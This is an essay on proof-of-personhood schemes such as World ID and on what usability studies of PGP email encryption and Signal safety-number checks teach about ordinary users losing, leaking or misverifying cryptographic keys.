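# Proof of personhood and ordinary users: what failed key management teaches

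## What proof of personhood is and what it asks of its users

Proof of personhood shows that an online account belongs to a real person, without requiring that person's name, and lets a service count each person only once. A forum or ticket shop that uses a well-designed scheme learns only that each account belongs to a different person. The proof usually comes from a secret key on the person's phone. Ordinary people have held such keys for three decades, first for encrypted email with the program PGP, and later for the messaging app Signal and for cryptocurrency wallets. Many of them have misused, lost, leaked or handed over their keys, and a scheme for the general public has to work for them too.

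### One party, many accounts

Proof of personhood is a defence against the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many people by running many accounts. The attack is old and often petty, but it can also be large. In 1999, MIT students stuffed a poll on the news site Slashdot, helped by their university's nearly seventeen million internet addresses (Ford and Strauss, 2008, *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*). When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, bots sent in nearly 18 million comments, according to a count cited in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

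In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party in a large network of computers with many different owners can always pose as many, except under assumptions that Douceur calls extreme and unrealistic. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for making sure the authority gives each party exactly one identity, so in practice somebody has to do it by hand or face to face. The survey adds that the authority must also find out about lost and stolen identities and cancel them. For this it relies on the people who hold the identities, who are often the only ones able to notice a loss or theft.

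Most websites never had such an authority and instead counted internet addresses, phone numbers or credit cards. Ford and Strauss object that some people have several of these and others have none.

The other substitute was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people were supposed to find easy and software hard. Bots could get past it from the start by forwarding the puzzle to a paid human worker for a fraction of a cent. Now software can solve the puzzles itself. *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a system that lets a person take over from an AI agent, reported in late 2025 that the agent still failed 36% of its CAPTCHA attempts in tests. By July 2026, *Broken Gates* (2026), a study of website defences against AI agents, cited a finding by Gao and colleagues that AI-powered solvers rival human workers across the major CAPTCHA providers. Harder puzzles are a poor answer. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood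 Credentials*, cite one study in which only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA on the first try, and another in which bots were both faster and more accurate than people.

Adler and colleagues describe two trends that undermine puzzles and other ways of telling people from AI systems online. AI systems write, look and browse more and more like people, and running many of them costs less each year. A selfie with a driving licence, or a pattern of natural-looking mouse movements, was good evidence only while it was hard to fake. They argue that AI systems still cannot pass as a person in the physical world or break sound cryptography. Proof of personhood relies on both limits. Somebody checks a body or a document once, offline, and cryptography lets the person prove online that they passed the check. Neither limit stops an AI system from using a key that the key's owner has given it.

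### Keys, credentials and three roles

A private key is a very large secret number from which a phone or computer derives a matching public key. In one common family of methods, the private key is $x$ and the public key is $G^x$, where $G$ is a fixed, publicly known value. A phone can compute $G^x$ from $x$ in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to compute $x$ from $G^x$, so the owner can publish the public key and keep the private one secret. To sign a message, the owner's software combines the message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the message and the key. The check succeeds for any signature made with the private key, whether by the owner, a thief or a program.

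With an ordinary signature, every website would see the same public key, and site operators could combine their records about its owner. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is typically "I know a private key that matches one of the public keys on this list". The website can verify that the visitor is on the list but cannot tell which entry is the visitor's.

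An issuer keeps the list, which records personhood credentials. A personhood credential is a digital statement, held by a person (the holder), that the issuer has found them to be a real and distinct human. The service that asks for proof is the verifier. In Adler and colleagues' sketch, the issuer first runs a uniqueness check, which tests that the applicant has not enrolled before, and then lets them add only one public key to the list. The private key stays with the applicant. When the holder later visits a verifier, their software sends a nullifier with the proof. This is a code derived from the credential for that one service or event, and it reveals a second use there without identifying the holder.

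Adler and colleagues set two requirements. First, an issuer gives each person at most one credential and takes measures, such as expiry dates, against theft and transfer. Second, nobody can trace what a holder does with the credential, even if the issuer and the verifiers pool their records. Both requirements are reasonable, but they conflict as soon as something goes wrong with a key.

### Where the idea came from

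Ford and Strauss's 2008 proposal relied on the fact that everyone has one body and can be in only one place at a time. On a fixed day each year, people would gather at local "pseudonym parties", where each would get a certificate and a hand stamp. The stamp would take a few days to wear off, so nobody could collect a second certificate elsewhere. The certificate was a sheet of paper with a login name and password for a server that the organisers ran. The holder could use it to open one account on each participating service, and a service could ban an abuser for the rest of the year without learning their name.

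The name dates from 2017, when *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, proposed the party as the basis for a cryptocurrency. Bitcoin shares out new coins by proof of work, which favours whoever can afford the most computing, and some rivals use proof of stake, which favours whoever already owns the most coins. Under proof of personhood, each attendee would have the same chance of receiving new coins. The organisers would film the event, shut the doors at a set time, record each attendee's public key and then mark that person with ink.

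The more important change for users was who kept the secret. In the 2008 version, a server knew which accounts belonged to the same certificate, and attendees had to trust its operators not to reveal this. Borge and colleagues removed that server by having attendees make their own key pairs at home before the party, using downloaded software. This improves privacy but makes each attendee solely responsible for keeping the secret.

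Adler and colleagues, a group of more than thirty that included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, extended the idea beyond cryptocurrency in 2024. They chose the broader term "personhood credential" because proof-of-personhood projects often had narrower aims, such as handing out a currency or votes. In their version, any institution that people trust could issue credentials. A state, for instance, could give one credential to each person who has a tax number, without using biometrics.

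### One user, from the Orb to a website

Tools for Humanity builds the largest scheme, World ID, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. Suppose Ana wants concert tickets that a seller reserves for verified people, one of the uses World has designed for. She installs the World ID app, which has been available in more than 150 countries since October, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The app offers some lesser proofs straight away, such as a quick phone check that somebody is present. For Proof of Human, which is meant to show that she is a unique person, she must go to an Orb, a camera device about the size of a football.

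The Orb photographs her irises. According to Tools for Humanity, it turns the image into numeric codes on the spot, puts an encrypted copy of the data on her phone and deletes its own. In *Prevent Double Human*, the blogger signumgc describes an enrolment event where visitors held their phones next to the device during the transfer and gave no name or ID. However, fragments of every enrolled person's codes remain in a system that keeps them unreadable. Some such record is unavoidable, because the uniqueness check has to compare each new visitor with everyone who enrolled before.

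Ana then opens the ticket site, which asks for proof that she is a person. Her app makes a proof for this site alone, with a nullifier attached. The site checks the proof, confirms that the nullifier is new, and sells her the tickets. If she tried to get a second allocation in the same sale, the repeated nullifier would reveal it. The site never receives her name, and it cannot link this visit to her visits to other sites.

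A site that asks only for this proof also does not learn whether Ana is holding the phone. Some verifiers do check this, including Zoom for its video calls. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that a badge appears only after three images match: the reference picture from the Orb, a fresh face scan on the participant's phone, and the video that the other participants see. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, lists Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck among the firms adopting World's technology, and the financial firms plan to keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff.

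About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The company had announced 6 million in July 2024. Rivals are much smaller. Proof of Humanity, in which existing members vouch for new ones, had some 17,000 members in 2022. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that people had used their World ID credentials 150 million times, or about eight times per person since the scheme began. Use is surely uneven, with a few heavy users and a great many people who enrolled once and hardly came back. Larger totals also circulate, such as Biometric Update's February 2026 figure of nearly 40 million app users, of whom over 17 million had passed the uniqueness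 check.

### The user's jobs, and four ways to fail

Ana's visit to the Orb was the easy part. She has seven jobs over the life of a credential, and World's history shows that designers can underrate the later ones. Until version 4.0, in April 2026, a World ID was tied to the one device its holder had used at enrolment. Version 4.0 introduced accounts that support several devices, recovery and key changes.

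| The user's job | What it involves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Get a key | Install an app, reach an issuer, pass the uniqueness check | The person gives up, or a "helper" sets up the key and keeps it |
| Check whose key it is | Make sure that a key belongs to the person it seems to belong to | The user trusts an impostor, or vouches for someone who has already enrolled |
| Keep it | Hold on to the key through new phones, breakages and long disuse | The key disappears, or a thief copies it |
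| Recover it | Convince the issuer, or friends chosen beforehand, that the claim is genuine | The owner stays locked out, or a thief recovers the key instead |
| Replace it | Get a new key and cancel the old one | The old key still works |
| Refuse to hand it over | Turn down buyers, employers, relatives and fake support staff | Somebody else acts as the holder |
| Let an AI agent act | Give the agent a limited permission that the user can withdraw | The agent gets the key itself |

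Most of the right-hand column involves four failures: the holder loses the key, a thief takes it, the holder passes it on for money or as a favour, or the issuer replaces it while the old one still works, so one person counts as two.

Someone who loses a password can usually reset it through an emailed link or, at worst, open a new account. A system that allows one credential per person rules out starting over with a new one. If Ana loses her keys and goes back to the Orb, the uniqueness check will show that her irises are already enrolled, and on that evidence alone she can't be told apart from a cheat seeking a second credential. To protect her privacy, the issuer may have kept no record of which credential was hers. In that case, as Adler and colleagues point out, it has no obvious way to know which one to restore or cancel. The loss also affects more than a lost password would, because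 she used the same credential with every verifier that asked for one.

Theft of a credential can harm its owner in ways that theft of a password does not. If the thief gets to the ticket sale first, the nullifier is already on the seller's list, and the site turns Ana away as a repeat customer. If the thief spams a forum and the forum bans the credential, Ana is banned too and cannot sign up again. A bank or an email provider can alert a customer to a strange login, but the issuer cannot warn Ana, because by design it learns nothing when someone uses a credential.

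Lending out a credential hurts everyone who relies on credentials to count people, whereas sharing a streaming password hurts the company that sells the subscription. Credentials are also scarce, so each one has a price. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" wherever a service doesn't limit how often a credential can be used. People would pass the check and then hand the account to a bot, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for pennies. With a limit, a farm would need a new person for every few accounts, but any one holder could still be tempted to lend or sell a credential. Some of the 23 people Ide and Sharma interviewed suggested regular biometric checks and expiring credentials, so that only the rightful holder could keep using one. The sample is too small to show how many people would accept the checks.

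Adler and colleagues note that quick recovery and cancellation make theft less attractive, because the thief will not control the stolen credential for long. But if it is too easy to cancel a credential and get another, the issuer can no longer enforce its limit of one per person. Websites can be more generous with password resets because a duplicate password harms no one.

Several measures can reduce these burdens. A service can make the credential optional, so that someone who loses it loses a privilege but keeps the account. Short expiry dates also help. The certificates of 2008 were valid for a year, so a lost or duplicate certificate mattered only until the next party. Adler and colleagues also want several issuers side by side, so that someone who has lost one credential can get another elsewhere. However, a determined person can then be counted once for each issuer the verifier accepts.

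## Creating and using a key: what PGP showed

Email offers the longest record of ordinary people making and using their own private keys. Phil Zimmermann developed the program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 to let people encrypt and sign their messages. The sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the matching private key can decrypt it. The sender signs the message with their own private key. To send one secure message, the sender therefore has to use keys belonging to two people and pick the right one for each job.

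### From key pair to revocation certificate

A new PGP user generates a key pair and chooses a passphrase, which locks the private key on the computer. The user then emails the public key to friends or posts it on a key server, an online directory where anyone can add a key under any name. The user gets other people's public keys the same way and has to judge whether each one is genuine, with some help from a "web of trust" in which users sign keys they have checked. Only then can the user encrypt a message with the recipient's public key and sign it.

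Users also have to prepare for losing a key. They need to copy their keys to another disk, because nobody can read mail encrypted for a private key that no longer exists. They also need a revocation certificate, a signed notice that the public key is no longer valid. Signing it requires the private key, so users have to make the certificate and store it before they lose the key or passphrase.

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, examined PGP 5.0, which its makers advertised to novices, and found that it handled key backup and revocation badly. The program reminded users to back up their keys somewhere other than the main hard drive, but its default location was its own folder on that drive. It asked the same bland question before deleting a public key, which the user could fetch again, as before deleting a private key, which was gone for good. To make a spare revocation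 certificate, the user had to back up the keys, revoke the key, back up the revoked version and then restore the first backup. Revoking a key also did not notify the key server, though a user could easily assume that it did.

### Twelve people, ninety minutes

Whitten and Tygar then gave the program to twelve people aged 20 to 49. All were experienced email users with at least some college education, and none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign, who had to send the candidate's itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted email. A researcher replied as the team members and gave hints when something went wrong. Participants had 90 minutes and could use the manuals.

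Four of the twelve participants completed the task. Three sent the secret itinerary unencrypted. Two of them noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it for him. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so nobody on the team could read it. The mistake is natural, since the same key locks and unlocks a front door. Only two of the seven later sent the team a correct message, and both needed fairly explicit hints. Another participant misunderstood the system and made a key pair for each team member but none for himself.

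Three people also feared that publishing their public key would send their private key to the server with it, because the program showed both keys as a single icon.

One participant forgot her passphrase during the session and had to make a new key pair. After three participants had each sent an encrypted message and read an encrypted reply, the researcher asked them to back up their keys and make a spare revocation certificate. None did so correctly. One made a practice key pair, revoked it, and apparently thought he had finished. Another backed up her keys, revoked the key she was using, and wrote to the campaign manager that she didn't know what to do next. The third ignored the request and carried on with something else. Three people are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they were among the most successful in the group.

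In Whitten and Tygar's explanation, people sit down to send email and hope that security will take care of itself. They also get poor feedback, because an unencrypted message goes out and arrives as smoothly as an encrypted one. And a mistake can be permanent, since nobody can be sure that a secret exposed for a minute went unread.

### The same mistakes with newer software

Later versions automated more of the work. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) tested PGP 9, which encrypted in the background. The screen did not show whether a message would be encrypted, or warn the sender if it had gone out unencrypted. None of the six users managed to encrypt.

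By 2015 PGP was available as a browser extension for Gmail. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested one such extension, Mailvelope, which had an average user rating of 4.6 out of 5. They recruited ten pairs of friends, all students, and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. One had to email tax details to the other, who had to reply, and both messages had to be encrypted. Each pair had 30 to 45 minutes.

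One pair succeeded, after using the full 45 minutes. It was the only pair in which somebody had already learned about public key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, encrypted a message with the sender's own public key. Three pairs generated a key pair in the friend's name, much as one of Whitten and Tygar's participants had done sixteen years earlier. One participant, whose friend could not open his message, exported his private key and emailed it to the friend with its password. The friend could then read the message, and so could anyone else who obtained that email. The researchers told the pair to try again without sending the private key.

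The participants were small groups of students in a laboratory, using software that was new to them. But students probably learn new software faster than most of the public, and these students had been told to encrypt. Several said they would have given up much sooner in real life.

### Twenty-seven years of university mail

*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese et al., 2022) measured the everyday use of email encryption and signing. It analysed 81.6 million emails that 37,089 users at a large university had exchanged over 27 years, and counted both PGP and S/MIME, a rival standard in which an authority certifies each user's key. Only 5.46% of the users, about 2,000 people, had ever used either. Encrypted messages made up 0.06% of the mail and signed messages 2.8%.

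S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, and so could write to each other securely, encrypted an average of only 3.36% of messages. People who read their mail in several programs encrypted and signed less. Stransky and colleagues see this as a sign that managing keys remains a burden after setup, which is plausible because each program needs its own copy of the key. *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013) counts eight or nine steps to import one S/MIME certificate from a file.

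The university data show that people rarely use keys when they can do without them, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than the failed tasks in the laboratory studies. Most university mail holds no secrets, and many people have never considered encrypting it. In a survey by Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Email*, more than 60% of email users did not know that encryption tools existed. *Why Doesn't Jane Protect Her Privacy?* argues that usability may not be the whole explanation, since many people have only a vague idea of how email works and who might read it.

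Technical training helps, but trained users still have trouble with encryption. *Encryption Struggles Persist* (Huq, Mahdad and Saxena, 2025) followed four semesters of a university cybersecurity course. Students had to import a teaching assistant's public key into the mail program Thunderbird and send a signed, encrypted email. With step-by-step instructions, all of them eventually succeeded, but some first had keys that their version of Thunderbird would not accept. One traced the problem to a blank line at the top of the key file. Students also could not tell whether their messages were encrypted, so the assistant had to write back to confirm it.

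The study's numbers need caution. They include only requests for help, so they leave out anyone who struggled alone or asked a classmate. The paper reports that about 20% of undergraduates and 22% of graduates emailed about problems in autumn 2023, but both figures seem to come from dividing the same 14 emails by the size of each class. The rate across both classes is about 10%. The paper also reports a perfect correlation between Thunderbird updates and requests for help, but this appears to rest on two semesters, and any two points lie on a straight line. The following semester had the fewest updates and the most emails. The remaining useful findings are the list of obstacles and the observation that trained students met them even though the teacher had given them the right key.

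### Would better software have solved it?

Many of these failures look like design faults, and better design does fix most of them for the first hour of use. In *Leading Johnny to Water*, Atwater, Bocovich and colleagues (2015) rebuilt Mailvelope so that it asked for a name and an email address, made the key pair without further questions, and looked up the recipient's public key automatically. Their 36 participants had no background in computer science or cryptography. The rebuilt extension scored 75 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, while the ordinary version had scored 34.5 in Ruoti and colleagues' test. The comparison somewhat favors the rebuilt version, because its key directory was simulated and no participant had to wait for a real friend to install the software.

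In *A Comparative Usability Study of Key Management in Secure Email* (2018), Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues removed that advantage by testing 47 pairs of friends. They built three versions of one email tool that differed only in how the keys were created. In the first, the sender made up a password and had to share it with the friend by some means other than email. In the second, the software made a key pair on installation and posted the public key to a directory. In the third, a server calculated each user's keys from their email address.

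| Version | Usability score | Average time to send the first secret | People who exposed a secret, out of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password chosen by the sender | 70.0 | 3 min 31 s | 10 |
| Key pair made by the software | 75.7 | 8 min 2 s | 1 |
| Keys made by a server | 77.3 | 3 min 30 s | 2 |

The ten people in the first row had emailed the password in readable form. The password was the only secret that somebody had to handle personally, and it leaked the most. *We're on the Same Page* (2015), an earlier test by much the same team, found a similar pattern. With two tools that managed keys automatically, one of 25 pairs exposed the secret information. With a third, which needed a shared password, 17 pairs sent the password in an ordinary email, though several participants said they would have used another channel in real life.

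Participants in the 2018 study could not repeat the mistake of the man who had mailed out his private key, because the tools had no function for revealing one. That safeguard is stronger than a warning, and it did not depend on people understanding the system. Only 4 of the 89 participants interviewed could explain what protected their messages in the version with automatic key pairs. Most thought that anyone who got into their email account could read everything.

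Hiding the work has drawbacks, too. In *We're on the Same Page*, people trusted a tool less when they couldn't see it doing anything. Hiding the work can also keep users from noticing that the protection is off. In *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) gave 51 people six email tasks each and recorded six leaks in 306 tasks. Three of the leaks happened because the tool was not running; users had to restart it whenever they reopened or refreshed Gmail. The same study compared one-click encryption with a version that first showed the scrambled text. It found no clear difference in usability, understanding or mistakes, but it was too small to detect a modest difference in understanding or mistakes.

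One objection to treating these good results as proof of a solution is that users don't have sole control of their keys. A server that can calculate everyone's private key can also read everyone's mail. When Ruoti and colleagues explained this in 2018, many participants still preferred the server, because it let them write to a friend who had not yet installed anything. That is a sensible choice for low-stakes email, but in a personhood scheme, a server with that power could impersonate any holder.

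The second objection is that the sessions lasted about an hour, and no participant replaced a laptop, forgot about the tool for a year or tried to cancel a key. In the university data, trouble seems to begin as soon as a user adds a second mail program, and creating a key automatically does not by itself copy it to that program. *Why Joanie Can Encrypt* describes one solution, in which each device makes its own key pair and the user only has to confirm that the devices belong together.

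### How far email resembles proof of personhood

Encrypted email needs two willing people, each with software and keys, while proof of personhood needs only one. When a user proves personhood to buy a ticket, the other party is a verifier's server, which professionals have set up. The user has no recipient's key to find or choose, so they cannot make the most common mistake in the 1999 and 2015 PGP studies, which was encrypting with one's own key. The success rates in those studies, four in twelve and one in ten, are therefore poor predictors of how many people would fail to enrol.

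Results from email suggest that tasks are easier when one person can do them alone. In the 2018 comparison, people using the version with automatic key pairs took more than twice as long to send a first message, mainly because the friend had to install the software first. At the university, signed messages outnumbered encrypted ones by more than forty to one. Senders need the recipient's key to encrypt a message but not to sign one. Some of the gap may also come from people who had set their mail program to sign everything. *Why Joanie Can Encrypt* tested a design in which the recipient's software encrypts each message on arrival, without the sender's help, and users called it intuitive and easy.

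People also have different motives for encrypting email and for proving personhood. Email works without encryption, so people don't bother to encrypt. A visitor to a ticket shop that requires proof of personhood has an immediate reason to provide it, and Reuter and colleagues found that 78% of email users wanted to make sure that nobody else could write in their name. But these motives apply only to the proof, and looking after the key remains a chore that people put off, as Whitten and Tygar described.

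Proof of personhood most resembles PGP in the jobs that a user does alone: remembering a passphrase, making a backup, preparing for revocation and keeping the private key private. The PGP studies report only a few problems with these jobs, such as one forgotten passphrase, two failed attempts at a revocation certificate and one private key sent to a friend. But such mistakes are more serious in proof of personhood. The woman who forgot her passphrase made a new key pair and carried on, which a limit of one credential per person rules out.

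### What this means for enrolment

The phone should make the key in the background while the person enrols. Borge and colleagues left attendees to make their own keys at home before the pseudonym party. The PGP evidence suggests that some would arrive with no key or with the wrong half of the pair, and others would have asked a friend to make it. The organisers could spot a missing key at the door, but they could not tell whether the friend had kept a copy. Having the issuer's server make the keys would be just as easy for users as making them on the phone, but it would let the issuer act as any user and trace what they did.

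Enrolment screens should also avoid cryptographic terms such as "key" and "signing". Four of Sheng and colleagues' users could not approve a key because they were looking for a way to "verify" it, and the program called this "signing". People in the 1999 test were unsure which icon was the public key and which was the private one. Nobody needs these words to prove that they are a person, so an app can say "this phone can now show that you are a real person" without further explanation. Ruoti and colleagues' interviews suggest that longer explanations would help little, since even people who used the tools well did not understand what protected them.

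The third lesson is that users can skip some steps without noticing. For each step of enrolment, a designer can ask what the person would see if it did not happen. If the phone fails to send a proof, the ticket site refuses the sale, and the person knows at once. But the person won't notice a missing backup until the phone breaks, or a missing revocation certificate until somebody steals the key.

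Software should either carry out key-management steps itself or refuse to finish until it has checked that they worked. Another screen of instructions is not enough. When Atwater and colleagues watched three people set up a PGP add-on for Thunderbird, all three tired of the explanations and clicked "next" through the rest. Cancelling a key should not depend on a document that its holder was supposed to prepare beforehand, since none of the three people whom Whitten and Tygar asked to prepare one succeeded.

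Users need to see that an automatic step has worked. Users of an earlier version of Ruoti and colleagues' tool complained that it encrypted so fast they doubted it had done anything, so the team added a 1.5-second delay for each recipient, with a message naming the person. Enrolment could end with a trial proof to a test site, which would show new holders what success looks like and reveal a faulty setup while the issuer's staff are still there to help.

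An enrolment app should not have a button that exports the private key. The student who emailed his key was trying to help a friend open a message, and a scammer could ask for the same favour. But if the key cannot leave the phone, a user who loses the phone also loses access, unless the scheme provides another way to regain it.

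## Checking whose key it is: Signal safety numbers and vouching

PGP users had to find the right public key for each person they wrote to, and in tests many picked the wrong one. Signal, WhatsApp and similar apps do this automatically. When Ana first writes to Ben, her app gets the public key for Ben's phone number from the company's server and encrypts the message with it. This lets more than a billion people use encryption without knowing that keys exist, but they rely on the server to send the right key.

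### The impostor in the middle

Suppose an attacker, Mallory, controls the server. When Ana's app requests Ben's key, the server sends one of Mallory's keys instead, and sends Ben's app another of Mallory's keys in place of Ana's. Mallory can then decrypt whatever Ana writes, read or change it, re-encrypt it with Ben's real key and pass it on. Ana and Ben see a normal encrypted chat.

In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, a post on Signal's blog, Yen (2026) calls this attack very advanced and unlikely. It would take a rogue insider, or an outsider who could get past a large cloud provider's security. Nobody had reported a real case by 2019, when Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019) staged a harmless one for *Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates into a problem*. The people most at risk are those someone would target individually, such as journalists and dissidents.

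If Mallory steps in before the first message, the apps have no earlier key to compare with the false one, so they show no warning. In an existing chat, Ana's app still has Ben's old key and can show her that the key has changed, but not whether Mallory stepped in or Ben got a new phone.

### How a safety number works

To find out, Ana and Ben can compare their safety number. *Question regarding Whatsapp/Signal Safety Numbers*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, sets out the calculation. Each phone does the following for both people:

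$$\text{half}(P) = \text{first 30 digits of } H^{5200}(K_P, \text{id}_P)$$

Here $K_P$ is the person's long-term public key, $\text{id}_P$ identifies their account, and $H$ is SHA-512, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled value of fixed length. The phone applies $H$ 5,200 times to slow down anyone trying keys in search of a match. It then sorts the two halves so that both phones show them in the same order, and displays them as twelve groups of five digits. If Ana's phone has Mallory's key instead of Ben's, Ben's half on her screen will differ from the one on his.

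The easiest way to compare safety numbers is for one person to scan a QR code on the other's phone. People who are apart can read the digits to each other on a call. According to Signal's *What is a safety number?*, a user can then mark the contact as verified, and if the number later changes, the app will ask for approval before sending anything.

To match all 60 digits, Mallory would have to try about $10^{30}$ keys for each person, which isn't feasible. But if Ana and Ben compare only the first and last groups, which come from different halves of the number, Mallory needs only a false key for Ana that matches five digits and a false key for Ben that matches five others. Each search takes around 100,000 tries, and a laptop could finish both within an hour.

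People do take such shortcuts. Tan and colleagues (2017) had 661 people compare these codes, which cryptographers call key fingerprints, in eight formats, and included near matches like those an attacker would use. Attackers succeeded 6% of the time with the best format and 72% with the worst. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) add in *Is that you, Alice?* that Tan's participants often compared only part of the code. They also describe an experiment by Dechand and colleagues in which people caught more attacks when the code was written as sentences than as a string of digits or letters, though they trusted the sentences less. Signal still chose digits. Its founder, writing as moxie0 (2016), explains in *Safety number updates* that word lists are hard to translate reliably, while every language the app supports has digits.

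### People who were told to check

Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, staged an attack on 28 computer science students in Vienna. Each student exchanged messages with "Bob", a researcher in another room, until the team swapped in a false key. The next message failed to send, and Signal displayed a notice that Bob's identity had changed. In the instructions, the team asked the students to verify Bob and told them they could call him into the room at any time.

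Seven of the 28 compared the keys correctly. Four accepted the new key without reading the notice, and eight never reached the screen that showed the keys. Of the 21 who failed, 13 thought they had succeeded. Six of these believed that accepting the new key was the verification, and four had met Bob or asked him questions. Even when the app showed the successful seven that the keys did not match, one student's reaction was "Well great, and now what?", and three of the seven put the mismatch down to a fault in the app.

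That version of Signal was partly to blame, because it displayed two long strings of letters and digits without explaining what to do with them. According to moxie0, users could not work out which string to compare with which, so in late 2016 Signal replaced the pair with one safety number for each conversation.

The larger problem, which clearer codes did not solve, is that people do not know the check exists or why it matters. Vaziripour and colleagues asked pairs of friends, most of them students, to pass on a credit card number while making sure they were really talking to each other and nobody else could read the messages. Every pair used WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn. The first 12 pairs got no lesson about keys and completed the check in 14% of attempts. Another 24 pairs first read a few slides saying that each app has a "key" and that both friends must see the same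 one, and they completed the check in 79% of attempts.

The higher figure overstates success because it includes pairs who sent the key through the chat they were supposed to be testing, where an attacker could have altered it. Seven of the 24 pairs did this in WhatsApp, and 10 did in Messenger. Finding and completing the check took 11 minutes on average, even though participants had just read that it was necessary. Viber did best, with 23 of 24 pairs succeeding, probably because it showed the key only once the two friends were on a call and then helped them read it out.

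The untrained pairs instead made video calls, listened for a familiar voice, asked questions that only the friend could answer, and in one case switched to Korean. These are good ways to find out whether the other person is Ben, but they do not reveal Mallory, because Mallory passes on the real Ben's messages. Two years later, Wu and colleagues found the same confusion among participants who thought the safety number tested the other person's identity. People seem to do better when a check resembles what they would do anyway. In a test of another app, which Vaziripour and colleagues summarise, 85% of 20 participants succeeded by confirming a shared secret, compared with 30% using a QR code and 20% using a fingerprint.

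Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2018) then rebuilt Signal for *Action Needed!* and tested it with 30 pairs of untrained users. A red bar in every unverified conversation prompted the user to verify the safety number, either by a phone call with the digits on screen or by a QR code. With the new version, 90% of people found and completed the check, compared with 30% with the ordinary one, and they did it faster. Many were still unsure what the check was for. The researchers also paid a small bonus for secure behaviour and kept the red bar on display until people complied. At home, most people would want to get rid of the bar.

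People can make serious mistakes even when they have strong motives to be careful. In *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024), 18 people played whistleblowers under an authoritarian government. They had to send secret files to journalists whose details they had on business cards, and one wrong decision would cost them a cash bonus. Every journalist was an impostor, and every check, done properly, would have shown it. Seven participants sent files to at least one impostor. Four of them had noticed that something did not match, but then asked the suspect "journalist" for proof in the same chat. The impostors could, for example, send the current safety number, which naturally matched the one on the participant's screen. The researchers note that some people seemed to find it hard to break off contact.

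### Thirty-three false alarms a year

Few people have such a motive in everyday use. Of Häring and colleagues' 18 participants, 15 had never checked a safety number in any app. innovations-report's *On the difficulties of performing authentication ceremonies* quotes a researcher who says hardly any figures exist on how often users do so. Nearly all users do see the notice that a contact's number has changed.

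Someone with 100 contacts who each change phones every three years would see about 33 safety number notices a year, almost certainly all harmless. (The figure is on the high side, because Signal says a new phone doesn't always change the number, though reinstalling the app can also change it.) Checking them all, at 11 minutes each, would take that person six hours a year and the contacts another six in total. If attackers targeted one user in 10,000 each year, which is far more than anyone has reported, those 10,000 users would see about 330,000 harmless notices for each real attack. Ignoring the notices is sensible, but it leaves the one real victim unprotected.

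A more disruptive warning gets more attention. Wu and colleagues simulated an attack on 45 pairs of people while they chatted about a holiday and shared photos. Signal reacted to a changed key in three different ways, depending on the state of the chat, and the team assigned 15 pairs to each. Of the 30 people whose messages failed to send, 13 felt there was some risk, as did 16 of the 30 whose messages the app blocked. Where the app only inserted a line in the chat saying that the safety number had changed, 4 of 30 did. One participant took the line as a good sign that the app was refreshing its security.

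Only 5 of the 45 pairs did the check. Some of the others had a good reason to skip it, since nobody needed to hide the photos. But 11 people flipped the switch that marks a contact as verified, and none of them understood it. Seven were just exploring, and flipping the switch cleared the warning. When the team reworded everything as a "privacy check" and explained what it involved, half of the participants understood its purpose, up from 16%.

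Loud warnings have drawbacks that a single laboratory session cannot show. Signal used to block all messages after a key change until the user approved the new key. Many users complained, moxie0 reports, and in 2016 the company introduced the quiet line in the chat as an alternative. It had also seen the effect of repeated false alarms when people posted their key fingerprints on Twitter or Facebook and forgot to update them after buying a new phone. Friends who checked would first conclude that somebody was intercepting their messages, and later that fingerprints were unreliable.

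### Logs that phones can check

Key transparency moves most of the work of checking keys to software. The company keeps a public log of which key belongs to which account, and it can add entries but never change or remove them. CONIKS, a 2015 research design by Melara and colleagues, introduced the idea. Meta (2023) brought it to WhatsApp, and Apple added an optional version to iMessage that year. Meta announced it for Messenger in 2025 (*Key transparency comes to Messenger*), and Signal followed in August 2026.

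Yen explains Signal's version by comparing the log with a ledger of addresses at a post office. If Mallory replaces Ben's key, the replacement becomes a new entry, and three kinds of check can expose it:

- Ben's phone regularly looks up his own entries and raises an alarm if it finds a key that it did not make.
- Ana's phone looks up Ben's key and compares it with the one it already has. She has to start this by tapping a button, and she should repeat it from time to time, because Mallory could restore the right key afterwards.
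- Outside auditors confirm that each new version of the log contains everything in the previous one plus a single new entry, and sign it. They sign only one version at each step, so the server can't show one log to Ana and another to Ben.

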